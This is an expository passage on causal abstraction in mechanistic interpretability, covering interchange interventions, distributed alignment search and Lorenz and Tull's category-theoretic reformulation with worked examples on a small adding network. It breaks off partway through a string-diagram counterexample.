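# Whether category theory helps mechanistic interpretability: the case of causal abstraction

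## Causal models, neural networks and causal abstraction

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence, try to reverse-engineer trained neural networks by examining the numbers inside them and working out which algorithms they run. Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every number in it and overwrite any of them. But researchers lack a description short enough for a person to follow, with some assurance that it fits the network's internals and not merely its outputs. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a description fits. Roughly, a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose the theory as a foundation for the whole field and restate about ten existing interpretability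 methods in its terms.

Several authors have since rewritten causal abstraction in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies processes by the ways they combine, but whether this helps is disputed. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, argue that causal abstraction has no unified formalism and no agreement on which of its many related definitions suits which situation. In their view, category theory supplies the missing language, with abstractions defined as "natural transformations" between models. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, independently reached a similar definition, which Lorenz and Tull consider, after a repair, a special case of their own. Advocates can point to more rigour, abstractions that compose, and one definition that covers many cases. Sceptics can answer that the formalism restates results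 already available from causal graphs, and that it has produced no new technique for analysing large trained networks. This section begins with the ordinary theory because any gain must be judged against it.

### Causal models and the forward pass

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one that fixes its value, or its probability distribution, from the values of certain other variables. Those other variables are its parents, and the rule is its mechanism. Adding three digits makes a small example, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used to introduce their method. A person might add the first two digits, keep the third in mind, and then add it on. Write A, B and C for the digits, S for the running sum, K for the digit kept in mind and O for the answer. The procedure then has three mechanisms:

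S = A + B,  K = C,  O = S + K.

The digits have no parents; whoever runs the model chooses their values. We can represent the model as a directed graph by drawing an arrow from each parent to its child, which gives arrows from A and B to S, from C to K, and from S and K to O. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, so this is a directed acyclic graph. We can therefore compute the variables in order, each after its parents, and get exactly one value for each.

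A causal model differs from a formula for the answer because one can intervene on it. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines a do-intervention as replacing a variable's equation with a chosen constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. On input (1, 2, 3), the adding model gives S = 3, K = 3 and O = 6. Setting S to 9 changes O to 12 but leaves A and B at 1 and 2, because effects run only along the arrows. The formula O = A + B + C gives the same answer as the model on every input, but this intervention is undefined for it because it does not contain S.

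Neural networks are also causal models, so *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) can use one notation for both networks and symbolic programs. Each neuron is a variable. Its parents are the neurons that feed into it, and its mechanism is a weighted sum followed by an activation function, with weights set by training. The forward pass, in which the network turns an input into an output layer by layer, computes the variables in the order of the arrows. No step involves chance, so the causal model is deterministic. A variable can also represent several neurons. For BERT, a language model with twelve layers, Geiger and colleagues used one vector-valued variable for each layer and each token (a word or piece of a word).

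Now suppose that a network with two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, does the adding task like this:

h1 = A + B + C,  h2 = A + B − C,  output = h1.

The network adds perfectly, but its graph looks nothing like the person's procedure. All three digits feed both neurons, only h1 feeds the output, and h2 feeds nothing. Causal abstraction is meant to settle questions such as whether this network computes A + B on the way to its answer. The network is the low-level model, and the person's procedure is the high-level model proposed to describe it.

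### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, sets part of a network to a value that the network computed on a different input. Setting a neuron to an arbitrary number would test little, because nobody knows in advance which number would stand for "the running sum is 9". The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the value of the part under study. The experimenter then runs the network on another input, the base, replaces that part's value with the recorded one, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. The same swap in the high-level model gives a prediction to compare with the network's output.

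If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), then S is 9 on the source in the high-level model, so replacing S on the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. The network's hidden state (h1, h2) is (6, 0) on the base and (15, 3) on the source. The table shows the results of patching different parts of the hidden state to try to replace S. Its last column covers every input of three digits from 0 to 9, which gives a thousand inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source.

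| Part patched | Hidden state afterwards | Output (prediction: 12) | Matches over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron h1 | (15, 0) | 15 | 10% |
| Neuron h2 | (6, 3) | 6 | 6.7% |
| Both neurons | (15, 3) | 15 | 10% |
| Direction (h1 + h2)/2 | (12, 6) | 12 | 100% |

Patching h1 fails because the neuron carries the third digit along with the sum of the first two. Patching h2 has no effect on the output. No other sets of hidden neurons remain to try, yet the network holds A + B separately from C. The quantity (h1 + h2)/2 equals A + B, and (h1 − h2)/2 equals C. Each is a weighted combination of the two neurons, which corresponds to a direction in the plane whose axes are h1 and h2. On the base these quantities are 3 and 3; on the source they are 9 and 6. Taking the first from the source, keeping the second from the base, and translating back into neurons gives h1 = 9 + 3 = 12 and h2 = 9 − 3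 = 6. The output is 12, as predicted. The network also reaches the patched state (12, 6) unaided on the input (4, 5, 3), so the patch has not put it in an unusual state. The other direction passes the matching test for K, with a patched state of (9, −3) and an output of 9, which is 1 + 2 + 6.

The last column of the table gives the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of tested interchange interventions on which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. This is a stricter standard than task accuracy. The Stanford AI Lab notes in a post explaining the method that a network can have perfect task accuracy but imperfect interchange-intervention accuracy. This is true of the adding network for every choice of neurons.

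All of h2's successes come from pairs in which the first two digits have the same sum in base and source, so the swap should change nothing. Geiger and colleagues guarded against such successes by singling out "impactful" pairs, on which the swap changes the high-level output. On these pairs h2 scores zero, while the neuron h1 still scores 10% because it succeeds whenever base and source have the same third digit. Among the hundred inputs that end in 3, for example, h1 is a perfect substitute for S. The 2021 paper measured partial fit by looking for the largest set of inputs within which every swap succeeds, which can reveal patterns that don't show up in an average score.

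A high score can also mislead if it is based on few swaps. A rival algorithm that adds B and C first and A last gives the same output as the first algorithm on every input, so only interventions can tell the two apart. With the same base and source as before, replacing the rival's intermediate sum gives 1 + 5 + 6, which is again 12, so the pair that seemed to confirm the first algorithm supports the rival equally well. A source of (0, 5, 6) separates them. Replacing A + B now gives 8, replacing B + C still gives 12, and the network patched along (h1 + h2)/2 outputs 8. No way of patching the hidden layer could make the rival fit, because the hidden layer depends on A and B only through their sum, and nothing downstream can recover A and B + C separately from that sum.

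### Constructive abstraction

Interchange interventions are experiments that, in the standard formulation, test whether the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable is a function of its own separate group of low-level variables. Beckers and Halpern defined this notion explicitly, and Geiger and colleagues adapted it to networks in their 2025 paper.

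To set up such an abstraction, one divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a remainder that the high-level model ignores. Each group gets an alignment map, a function from the values of its variables to the values of the high-level variable. The map must reach every high-level value, so that the algorithm contains no states without a counterpart in the network. Taken together, the alignment maps form a translation τ from complete states of the low-level model L to complete states of the high-level model H. They also fix a translation ω of interventions: setting a whole group of low-level variables to some values corresponds to setting its high-level variable to the translated value. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every low-level intervention i that ω covers,

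τ(the state of L under i) = the state of H under ω(i).

In words, intervening and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then intervening. Beckers and Halpern require alignment maps that cover every possible low-level value, but Geiger and colleagues allow maps that omit some values. This suits neural networks because many combinations of activations never occur on any input and need not mean anything.

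One of Beckers and Halpern's examples shows why the restriction to whole groups matters. It has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a high-level model that records only how many votes each group casts for a proposal. Fixing the choices of all 33 voters in a group corresponds to fixing the group's total, but fixing one voter's choice has no high-level counterpart, because the total still depends on the other 32.

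Beckers and Halpern tied interventions closely to the translation of states to fix problems with an earlier, looser definition. In the "exact transformation", which Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017, the modeller chooses the permitted interventions and the translation between them separately from the translation of states. Beckers and Halpern showed that two unrelated models can then be exact transformations of each other, provided that the only permitted intervention is to do nothing and that each model puts all its probability on a single state. Their second example works even when the relation must hold for every probability distribution. X2 copies X1 in one model, while the two variables are independent in the other. If the copying model permits only interventions on X1, and the other permits only interventions that set both variables to the same value, each model counts as a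 description of the other, although they disagree about whether X1 causes X2. Both examples fail once the translation of states determines the translation of interventions and must reach every high-level state.

The definition explains the table for the adding network. If S is assigned the group {h1}, no alignment map can exist, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (0, 0, 6) both give h1 = 6 while S is 3 on one and 0 on the other. The group {h2} fails for a similar reason. The group {h1, h2} has the alignment map (h1 + h2)/2, but it leaves no neuron for K, and setting both neurons fixes the output at 15 where the algorithm gives 12. So the person's procedure is not a constructive abstraction of this network as long as the low-level variables are neurons. If we rewrite the network with the variables s = (h1 + h2)/2 and k = (h1 − h2)/2, its mechanisms become s = A + B, k = C and output = s + k,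 which are exactly the steps of the person's procedure.

Rewriting the neurons as s and k loses no information, since we can recover the neurons from them, but it changes what counts as an intervention. Setting s to 9 replaces the value of h1 by 9 + (h1 − h2)/2 and the value of h2 by 9 − (h1 − h2)/2, where the right-hand sides use the values that the old mechanisms would have produced. An ordinary do-intervention cannot express this, because it discards the old mechanism and sets the variable to a constant. Geiger and colleagues therefore extended the theory to interventionals, which are rules that turn old mechanisms into new ones, and worked out when a family of these rules behaves like ordinary do-interventions. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and the later of two interventions on the same variable must override the earlier one. Setting s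 and k satisfies both conditions, which gives a precise sense in which directions, like neurons, can be parts of a network.

They also showed that every alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables into groups, and merging values that the high-level model does not distinguish. To illustrate this, they built a small network by hand for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source, and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two. A computer can check all of these, but an exhaustive check is not feasible for a network that reads ordinary text. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025)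 equates perfect interchange-intervention accuracy on all variables with agreement under all possible interventions, but on a large network researchers test only a sample, so the score is an estimate.

### How distributed alignment search finds directions

We can find the right directions in the adding network with a little algebra. But a hidden layer of a trained network may have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and nobody can find the directions just by looking at the weights. Earlier work tested one candidate group of neurons after another, which is slow and cannot succeed in cases like the adding network.

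Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, replaced the search over neurons with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activation space. They motivated it with a two-neuron network for logical "and" whose weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees. Matching neurons with inputs fails in this network, but the match is perfect once the hidden layer is rotated back by 20 degrees, so the failure came from an arbitrary choice of axes.

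DAS starts from a high-level model and a hidden layer that the researcher has chosen. It multiplies the layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix R, which changes the axes without stretching or squashing anything. The researcher assigns some of the new coordinates to each high-level variable and leaves the rest unassigned; *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this leftover part as room for activity that has no bearing on the behaviour. For a base b, a source s and one high-level variable, the patched layer is

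R⁻¹ (the variable's coordinates of R·h(s), together with all other coordinates of R·h(b)),

where h(b) and h(s) are the layer's activations on the two inputs. The rest of the network then runs as usual. A loss function measures how far the output lies from the high-level model's output under the matching swap, and gradient descent adjusts R to reduce that loss over many bases and sources. The network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen throughout. Only the alignment changes.

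With two neurons the whole search comes down to one angle. Let θ be the angle between the patched direction and the h1 axis. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the output after patching is

6 + 9 cos²θ + 3 sin θ cos θ.

At 0 degrees the patch changes only h1 and the output is 15. At 90 degrees it changes only h2 and the output is 6. At 45 degrees, the direction (h1 + h2)/2, the output is 12, which is the target. But an angle of about −26.6 degrees also gives 12, so this pair alone does not determine the direction. With the source (0, 5, 6), the target is 8, but −26.6 degrees gives 10.4 and 45 degrees gives 8. The method therefore needs many swaps to find 45 degrees, the only angle that gives the target for every pair.

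A rotation suits the purpose because it is invertible, so the patched layer can go back into the network, and because it keeps the new axes perpendicular, so replacing one variable's coordinates leaves the others' unchanged. Neither property requires the map to be linear. According to the 2023 paper, other invertible, differentiable maps would work in principle but are harder to implement efficiently.

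The 2023 paper's clearest test used a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality, where a guess is right half the time. For the algorithm that computes both equalities, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer of a 16-neuron version. The best brute-force alignment with groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. These are the best of three runs, scored on the same swaps used to fit the rotation, but the gap is large. A rival high-level model that stores only the identity of the first object stayed close to 0.5. Geiger and colleagues then looked inside the directions that represent "the first pair matches" and tried to extract the first object's identity from them. They got 0.51, no better than chance, which is good evidence that this network represents sameness itself and not a list of the objects. (A language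 model that they also tested did not pass this last check.)

As a control, they ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform the task at chance. DAS did not improve accuracy in small networks, but accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They concluded that DAS cannot construct new behaviour from random structure. But the rise shows that the search can exploit random structure in a wide enough layer, so a high score is weaker evidence when the layer is very wide.

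Rotations have a further limit, because a layer of n neurons has at most n perpendicular directions. Networks may represent more than n concepts by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The smallest case, which Englberger and Dhami use as an example, is three concepts in a two-dimensional space. Sparse autoencoders address superposition by learning to translate activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and to reconstruct the activations from those features. The reconstruction is never perfect, so Geiger and colleagues treat the result as an approximate description of the network.

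### What would count as a practical gain

Everything up to this point uses ordinary notation: sets, functions, equations and some linear algebra. It has already been useful, in ways that give the categorical version something to be measured against. A practical gain, for interpretability, is one of four things:

- **An error found.** Beckers and Halpern's unrelated models exposed a definition that was too permissive.
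- **A new checkable condition.** The equation behind interchange interventions turned "the network computes A + B" into something an experiment can refute.
- **A better procedure.** DAS replaced a brute-force search that could miss the answer altogether.
- **A new finding about a trained network.** The hierarchical-equality network represents sameness without keeping the identities of the objects.

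A shorter proof or a more elegant definition may be worth having for its own sake, but it belongs on this list only if it leads to one of the other items.

One way to test whether a result in a categorical paper needed category theory is to restate it in ordinary notation, using groups of variables, alignment maps and equations. If the restatement is about as short and its proof about as easy, the credit belongs to causal abstraction. If the restatement is much longer, or if the categorical version prompted a question that people using ordinary notation had not thought to ask, category theory deserves some of the credit.

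## Causal abstraction written in a Markov category

Category theorists describe a system by how its processes combine, without specifying what the things inside it are made of. Applying this approach to causal abstraction takes a few definitions. The network that adds three digits can illustrate nearly all of them.

### Chaining processes and running them side by side

A category consists of objects and processes between them, called morphisms. A process f: A → B has an input object A and an output object B. If the output object of f is the input object of g, the two have a composite g ∘ f, which means "first f, then g". In a chain of three processes, it makes no difference which neighbouring pair we combine first. Every object also has an identity process, and composing another process with it leaves that process unchanged.

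The standard category for causal models has finite sets as objects and stochastic matrices as processes. Lorenz and Tull call it FStoch. A stochastic matrix from X to Y has one column for each element x of X and one row for each element y of Y. The entry in column x and row y is the probability of getting y from x, so each column sums to 1. Composition is matrix multiplication.

Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, use a toy matrix f that gives the chance of cancer for non-smokers and smokers. Suppose that a scan for cancer has the (invented) error rates in a second matrix g. The product then gives the chance of each scan result for non-smokers and smokers:

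```
f:                  non-smoker    smoker
   no cancer           0.9         0.7
   cancer              0.1         0.3

g:                  no cancer     cancer
   negative scan       0.9         0.2
   positive scan       0.1         0.8

g ∘ f:              non-smoker    smoker
   negative scan       0.83        0.69
   positive scan       0.17        0.31
```

The last entry is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.31, which adds the probabilities of the two ways a smoker can get a positive scan. The multiplication also relies on the causal assumption that smoking can affect the scan only through cancer, because g has no input for smoking.

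Processes can also run side by side. The parallel composite f ⊗ g takes a pair of inputs to a pair of outputs, and its probabilities are the products of those of f and g. For two unrelated smokers, f ⊗ f gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 that both get cancer. A probability distribution is a process with no input, so its matrix has a single column. If that column has a 1 in one row and zeros elsewhere, the process always outputs the value for that row.

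Adding two operations, copying and discarding, turns this into a Markov category, a mathematical setting for random or deterministic processes that can be chained or run side by side, and whose values can be copied or discarded. Copying sends a value x to the pair (x, x), and the matrix for discarding is a row of 1s. Copying a value and then discarding one copy must give back the original value, the order of the copies must make no difference, and copying a pair must mean copying each member. Finally, running any process and discarding its output must be the same as discarding its input. For matrices, this means that each column sums to 1.

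In a Markov category, copying a process's output is not in general the same as copying its input and running the process on each copy. For example, tossing a fair coin and copying the result gives two heads or two tails, each with probability 1/2, while tossing two fair coins gives four outcomes, each with probability 1/4. Category theorists call a process deterministic when the two procedures give the same result, a definition that doesn't mention probabilities. In FStoch, the deterministic processes are exactly the ordinary functions, whose matrices have a single 1 in each column.

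Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, developed the framework and credits earlier work by Golubtsov and by Cho and Jacobs. His main argument for it is that the same axioms hold for finite probability, Gaussian noise, probability on general measurable spaces, processes that unfold in time, and even functions with several possible values and no probabilities. A theorem that follows from the axioms is therefore true in all of these settings, and Fritz proved abstract versions of several classical theorems of statistics this way. He compares working directly with measure theory to programming in machine code. He also expects some details of his definitions to change.

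Describing neural networks requires only a little of this generality. Their activations are real numbers, so they fall outside FStoch. But a forward pass involves no randomness, so it fits in the category of sets and functions, another Markov category, in which every process is deterministic.

### From a causal graph to a functor

A string diagram is a drawing of processes as boxes joined by wires, with exact rules for when two drawings are equal. To turn a directed acyclic graph into one, we draw a wire for each variable and a box for each mechanism, with the parents' wires going in and the variable's own wire coming out. Where a variable has several children, its wire splits at a copy. The person's procedure for adding three digits looks like the drawing on the left, read from bottom to top:

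```
  The adding procedure             With S opened

          O                              O
          |                              |
        [ o ]                          [ o ]
        |   |                          |   |
        S   K                          S   K
        |   |                          |   |
     [ s ] [ k ]              x   x    | [ k ]
     |  |    |                |   |    |   |
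     A  B    C                A   B    S   C

                              (x marks a discard)
```

A causal graph draws variables as points and leaves the mechanisms implicit. A string diagram draws the mechanisms too, and shows which variables are inputs, which are outputs and which are unobserved. In *Causal models in string diagrams*, Lorenz and Tull (2023) call the diagrams that arise from causal graphs "network diagrams" and match them one to one with directed acyclic graphs.

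So far the boxes are only labels, with no numbers attached. All the diagrams we can build from a graph's boxes, together with copying and discarding, form a category whose objects are lists of variables and whose processes are the diagrams. We add numbers with a functor, a translation from one category to another that preserves composition. A functor between Markov categories must also preserve parallel composition, copying and discarding.

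In this language, a causal model is a functor from a graph's diagrams to FStoch or another Markov category. We choose a set of values for each variable and a matrix for each box. These choices determine the functor, because the matrix for any larger diagram must be the composite of the matrices for its boxes. In the adding procedure, S ranges from 0 to 18, so the box s is a matrix with 19 rows and 100 columns, one column for each pair of digits. The box k is the 10 × 10 identity matrix, and o is a matrix with 28 rows and 190 columns. The whole diagram is o ∘ (s ⊗ k), with 28 rows and 1,000 columns. Its column for the input (1, 2, 3) has a 1 in the row for 6 and 0s elsewhere.

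Jacobs and colleagues proved that the Bayesian networks on a given graph correspond one to one to functors of this kind. (Their diagrams also include a uniform distribution for each variable.) A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. The proof consists of reading the tables as matrices and the matrices as tables, so it confirms that the translation is faithful but adds nothing to what we know about Bayesian networks. Jacobs and colleagues want to separate the diagram from the numbers. If two diagrams are equal by the rules, they yield equal matrices whatever numbers we put in the boxes.

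### Opening a wire

The separation is convenient for interventions, because an intervention is an edit to the diagram. Jacobs and colleagues introduce interventions with a dispute between a scientist and a tobacco company. The scientist reads the matrix f as evidence that smoking causes cancer, while the company suggests a hidden common cause, such as a genetic condition that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. The observed distribution of smoking and cancer can't settle the dispute, but a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or not would. In the diagram, the trial corresponds to removing the box that produces smoking, discarding that box's inputs, and connecting a uniform distribution to the loose wire. Jacobs and colleagues call this operation surgery, and it is itself a functor from diagrams to diagrams.

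Lorenz and Tull also remove the box, but they leave the wire open, so the variable becomes one more input. The drawing on the right shows the result for S, which they write Do(S). This function takes (a, b, c, S) to S + c and ignores a and b. Plugging in 9 for S gives the ordinary do-intervention that sets S to 9. An interchange intervention connects the same open wire to a second copy of the model, which runs on the source input.

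Their theory uses this distinction between an open wire and a particular value on it throughout. A query is a question about a model, such as what it outputs under a given kind of intervention. Do(S) with the output O is an abstract query because it specifies no value, while Do(S = 9) is a concrete query. We can open any subset of the adding procedure's three computed variables and report any subset, so it has 8 × 8 = 64 abstract do-queries. The queries generate a small category, and a second functor maps each query to the matrix or function that the model computes for it.

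### The consistency equation

Suppose that we have a low-level model L and a high-level model H. For each high-level variable X, let π(X) be the group of low-level variables that represents it, and let τ_X be the alignment map from values of π(X) to values of X. Lorenz and Tull require alignment maps to be deterministic and to reach every high-level value. If Q_H is a high-level query with input X and output Y, and Q_L is the low-level query that corresponds to it, the two are consistent when

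τ_Y ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ_X.

The left-hand side applies the low-level query and then the alignment map, while the right-hand side applies the alignment map and then the high-level query. This is the usual condition for causal abstraction, except that the value of the intervention is now an input, so one equation between functions replaces a separate equation for each value.

The consistency equation is the condition for the alignment maps to form a natural transformation, a family of maps between two functors that gives the same result whether we apply it before or after each process. Both functors start from the high-level queries. The first looks up the corresponding low-level query and returns what L computes for it. The second returns what H computes for the original query. The alignment maps take the values used by the first functor to the values used by the second.

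Two consequences follow from the general theory. For a list of variables, the alignment map is just the individual maps placed side by side, so the value of one high-level variable never depends on the group that belongs to another. And consistency carries over to chains. If Q leads from X to Y and R leads from Y to Z, and both are consistent, then

τ_Z ∘ R_L ∘ Q_L = R_H ∘ τ_Y ∘ Q_L = R_H ∘ Q_H ∘ τ_X,

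so nobody needs to check R ∘ Q separately. In a diagram, this means that we can slide the alignment maps from the top of a chain to the bottom. They also slide through copies, but only because they are deterministic.

The rule about chains, however, adds little for do-queries. Lorenz and Tull acknowledge in an appendix that their categories of queries have hardly any interesting composites, apart from queries placed side by side. For these queries, saying that the alignment maps form a natural transformation just means that one equation holds for each query. The term "natural transformation" becomes informative when the processes being compared can be chained together, as mechanisms can.

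### The adding network after rotation

In the adding network the two hidden neurons compute h1 = A + B + C and h2 = A + B − C, and the output copies h1. An orthogonal matrix, the kind that distributed alignment search learns, can replace the neurons with the coordinates

u = (h1 + h2)/√2 and v = (h1 − h2)/√2.

To derive the mechanisms for the new coordinates, Lorenz and Tull's method first packs the whole network into one function. It takes a value for every variable and returns, for every variable, the value that its mechanism would produce from those values. Inputs simply return themselves. For the hidden neurons and the output, the function returns A + B + C, A + B − C and h1. Now we translate from the new coordinates to the neurons, apply the function, and translate back. The result is

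u = √2(A + B),  v = √2·C,  output = (u + v)/√2.

We can read the new parents off these formulas. The coordinate u depends only on A and B, v depends only on C, and the output depends on both u and v. The method works only if the new graph has no cycles, which is true here.

The proposed abstraction matches S with u and K with v. The alignment maps divide by √2, so τ_S(u) = u/√2 and τ_K(v) = v/√2, while the digits and the output stay the same. The hidden variables and S, K and O can take any real value, which makes the change of coordinates reversible. There are eight sets of computed variables to open, and four of them leave the output to be computed. The table gives the output for those four on digits a, b and c.

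| Opened variables | Low-level query, then alignment map | Alignment map, then high-level query |
|---|---|---|
| None | (√2(a + b) + √2·c)/√2 | (a + b) + c |
| S | (u + √2·c)/√2 | u/√2 + c |
| K | (√2(a + b) + v)/√2 | (a + b) + v/√2 |
| S and K | (u + v)/√2 | u/√2 + v/√2 |

The two sides agree in every row. They also agree for S and K, because an opened variable returns its translated input and an unopened one gives a + b or c on both sides. The remaining four sets also open the output, which fixes it at the same value on both sides and affects nothing else. The other queries report fewer variables, and their equations follow by discarding outputs. So all 64 do-queries are consistent, and the procedure is a constructive abstraction of the rotated network.

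With u = 9√2 and c = 3, the second row gives 12, the same result as the patching experiment. The row holds for every u and c, so it covers infinitely many interventions. This is an advantage of an open wire over a concrete value, but it does not depend on category theory, since the table uses only school algebra.

The first row also shows that whether the equation holds depends on which queries we choose. If we ask only for the final output and never intervene, it holds for any two models that compute the same sum, including the rival procedure that adds B and C first, which patching ruled out. The general definition of an abstraction doesn't specify which queries to use, so anyone using it still has to decide which interventions an explanation must get right.

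### Downward and upward abstractions

Lorenz and Tull distinguish two kinds of abstraction by the direction in which each maps queries. In a downward abstraction, a functor sends each high-level query to one low-level query, and the alignment maps form a natural transformation in the way just described. The rotated adding network has a downward abstraction, which sends Do(S) to Do(u) and Do(K) to Do(v).

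An upward abstraction sends low-level queries to high-level ones. It suits concrete interventions, because many of them can have the same high-level meaning. In Beckers and Halpern's example with groups of 33 voters, there are more than a billion ways of fixing the individual votes in a group so that the total is 16. Nothing singles out one of them as the counterpart of "set the total to 16", but each has a definite total, so the translation has to run upwards. It is also partial, since fixing a single vote has no high-level counterpart. With open wires the ambiguity disappears, because "open the group's total" corresponds to "open all 33 votes".

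A downward abstraction produces an upward one whenever its alignment maps reach every high-level value. We plug a low-level value x into the opened group, and the upward translation sends

Do(π(S) = x) to Do(S = τ(x)).

The reverse is not always possible. An upward abstraction can also be expressed less directly as a natural transformation, because its queries and alignment maps do not fit together in one square of functors. Lorenz and Tull express it as one by inserting an intermediate model with a separate copy of each translatable low-level query, and then using two downward abstractions.

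They regard downward abstractions as more fundamental than upward ones. They think researchers have worked with upward abstractions mainly because the field started from concrete interventions and was unfamiliar with models that have open inputs. Their view is plausible for constructive abstraction, but they make an exception for distributed abstractions, which matter most for neural networks. In a distributed abstraction, a high-level variable corresponds to a direction rather than a group of neurons.

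Setting a direction, such as u in the adding network, is not a do-intervention on the original neurons, so Lorenz and Tull get from the neurons to the person's procedure in two steps. The change of coordinates is an upward abstraction from the original network to the rotated one, and the constructive abstraction then leads from the rotated network to the procedure. The composite is an upward abstraction, so the simpler downward definition covers only the second step.

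### What Theorem 25 establishes

Theorem 25 in Lorenz and Tull's 2026 paper formally links the new definitions to the old one. If all the computed variables of the high-level model H count as outputs, then a constructive abstraction from L to H is equivalent to a downward abstraction between their abstract do-queries in which the inputs of H correspond to the inputs of L.

One direction of the proof starts from a constructive abstraction and sends Do(S) to Do(π(S)). The consistency equation holds by definition for queries that report every output, and discarding outputs proves it for the other queries. The other direction starts from a downward abstraction, whose functor must send Do(S) to Do(π(S)) because no other low-level query has the right inputs. The high-level query that opens every computed variable at once must therefore map to a low-level do-query. A do-query lists each of its inputs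 only once, so no low-level variable can belong to two groups.

The ordinary definition simply stipulates that the groups must not overlap, whereas here the stipulation follows from the requirement that queries go to queries. This is a small economy. Otherwise the theorem is a translation. Write L(i; G = x) for the outputs of L on input i when we set the group G to x, and likewise for H. In ordinary notation, the condition is that

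τ(L(i; π(S) = x)) = H(τ(i); S = τ(x))

for every set S of computed high-level variables, every input i and every value x. That is no longer than the categorical version, and checking it takes the same work. Lorenz and Tull write that their version exposes constructive abstraction as an entirely structural notion, by which they mean that it refers to no particular intervention values. But the ordinary equation refers to none either, once it ranges over all of them. By the test of restating a result in ordinary notation, Theorem 25 is not a practical gain. It is evidence that the general definition has the standard case right, which a general definition needs before anybody can rely on it elsewhere.

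### How the formalism came together

Most parts of the formalism come from work in probability theory and causal inference that was not about the internals of neural networks. Lorenz and Tull trace the diagrams in their 2023 paper to Coecke and Spekkens, who drew Bayesian inference in a graphical language from quantum theory, and to Fong, who had the idea of generating a category from a causal graph. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi added interventions in a 2018 preprint, published in conference proceedings in 2019. Fritz gave Markov categories their name and standard axioms in a 2019 preprint, published in a journal in 2020.

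These works describe one causal model at a time. Rischel and Weichwald turned to relations between models in 2021, studying how abstractions compose and how composition affects bounds on their errors. Otsuka and Saigo used natural transformations to relate causal models in 2022. Englberger and Dhami call that work the closest to their own but consider it less suitable for abstraction. Lorenz and Tull likewise judge that it fits equivalent models better than models at different levels of detail.

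Lorenz and Tull's treatment of do-queries depends on open causal models, which come from their 2023 paper. They meant that paper partly as a teaching text, and claimed benefits mainly for clarity, pedagogy and foundational questions.

Englberger and Dhami combined these ideas in 2025. In their definition, a functor sends high-level diagrams to low-level diagrams, and deterministic alignment maps form the natural transformation. This definition later needed a correction. The functor acts on mechanisms directly, with no separate category of queries. They also tried reversing the natural transformation. In a chain A → B → C, their main definition lets us merge values of B that have the same effect on C. The reversed definition lets us merge values of B if A influences only which merged group B falls into, not the proportions within the group. In their example, we can still group voters with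 different initial leanings if the total number of votes captures everything that advertisements change.

The main addition in Lorenz and Tull's 2026 paper is the separate category of queries, which lets them compare models by their behaviour under intervention without first matching their mechanisms. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction (Extended Abstract)*, a short version for applied category theorists, they urge that community to contribute to the study of causal abstraction and cite mechanistic interpretability among its uses.

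## Whether the categorical definitions add rigour

The argument that category theory makes causal abstraction more rigorous has three premises:

1. Informal talk of one model abstracting another hides choices, such as which interventions the two models must agree on.
2. Nobody can write a categorical definition without making those choices openly.
3. Open choices make mistakes easier to find.

The first premise is well supported. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) sorts the existing definitions by which properties they require and at which layer of the model. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) points out that most definitions assume that low-level interventions with the same high-level translation have the same effect. If we replace three variables with their sum, the assumption fails whenever two settings with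 the same sum lead to different outcomes.

The second premise is true of any formal definition. A natural transformation requires two functors and a family of maps, while the ordinary definition requires groups of variables, alignment maps and a set of interventions. So the categorical version adds rigour only if it exposes or prevents mistakes that ordinary notation does not.

### A second diagram for the same intervention

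Englberger and Dhami match interventions with string diagrams. For a given causal graph, they keep only the diagrams in which each mechanism's box appears at most once. Their Proposition 2.1 is that exactly one such diagram leads from any set of variables A to any set B, and that it represents the distribution of B when we set A. In a one-sentence proof, they assert that the boxes stack in only one way.

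Lorenz and Tull refute this in an appendix with two variables. In the graph X → Y, a box c_X produces X from nothing and a box c_Y produces Y from X. Two different diagrams lead from X to Y:

```
  Use the given X        Discard it and sample X afresh

        Y                           Y
        |                           |
     [ c_Y ]                     [ c_Y ]
        |                           |
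        |                        [ c_X ]
        |
        |                           x
        |                           |
        X                           X

                          (x marks a discard)
```

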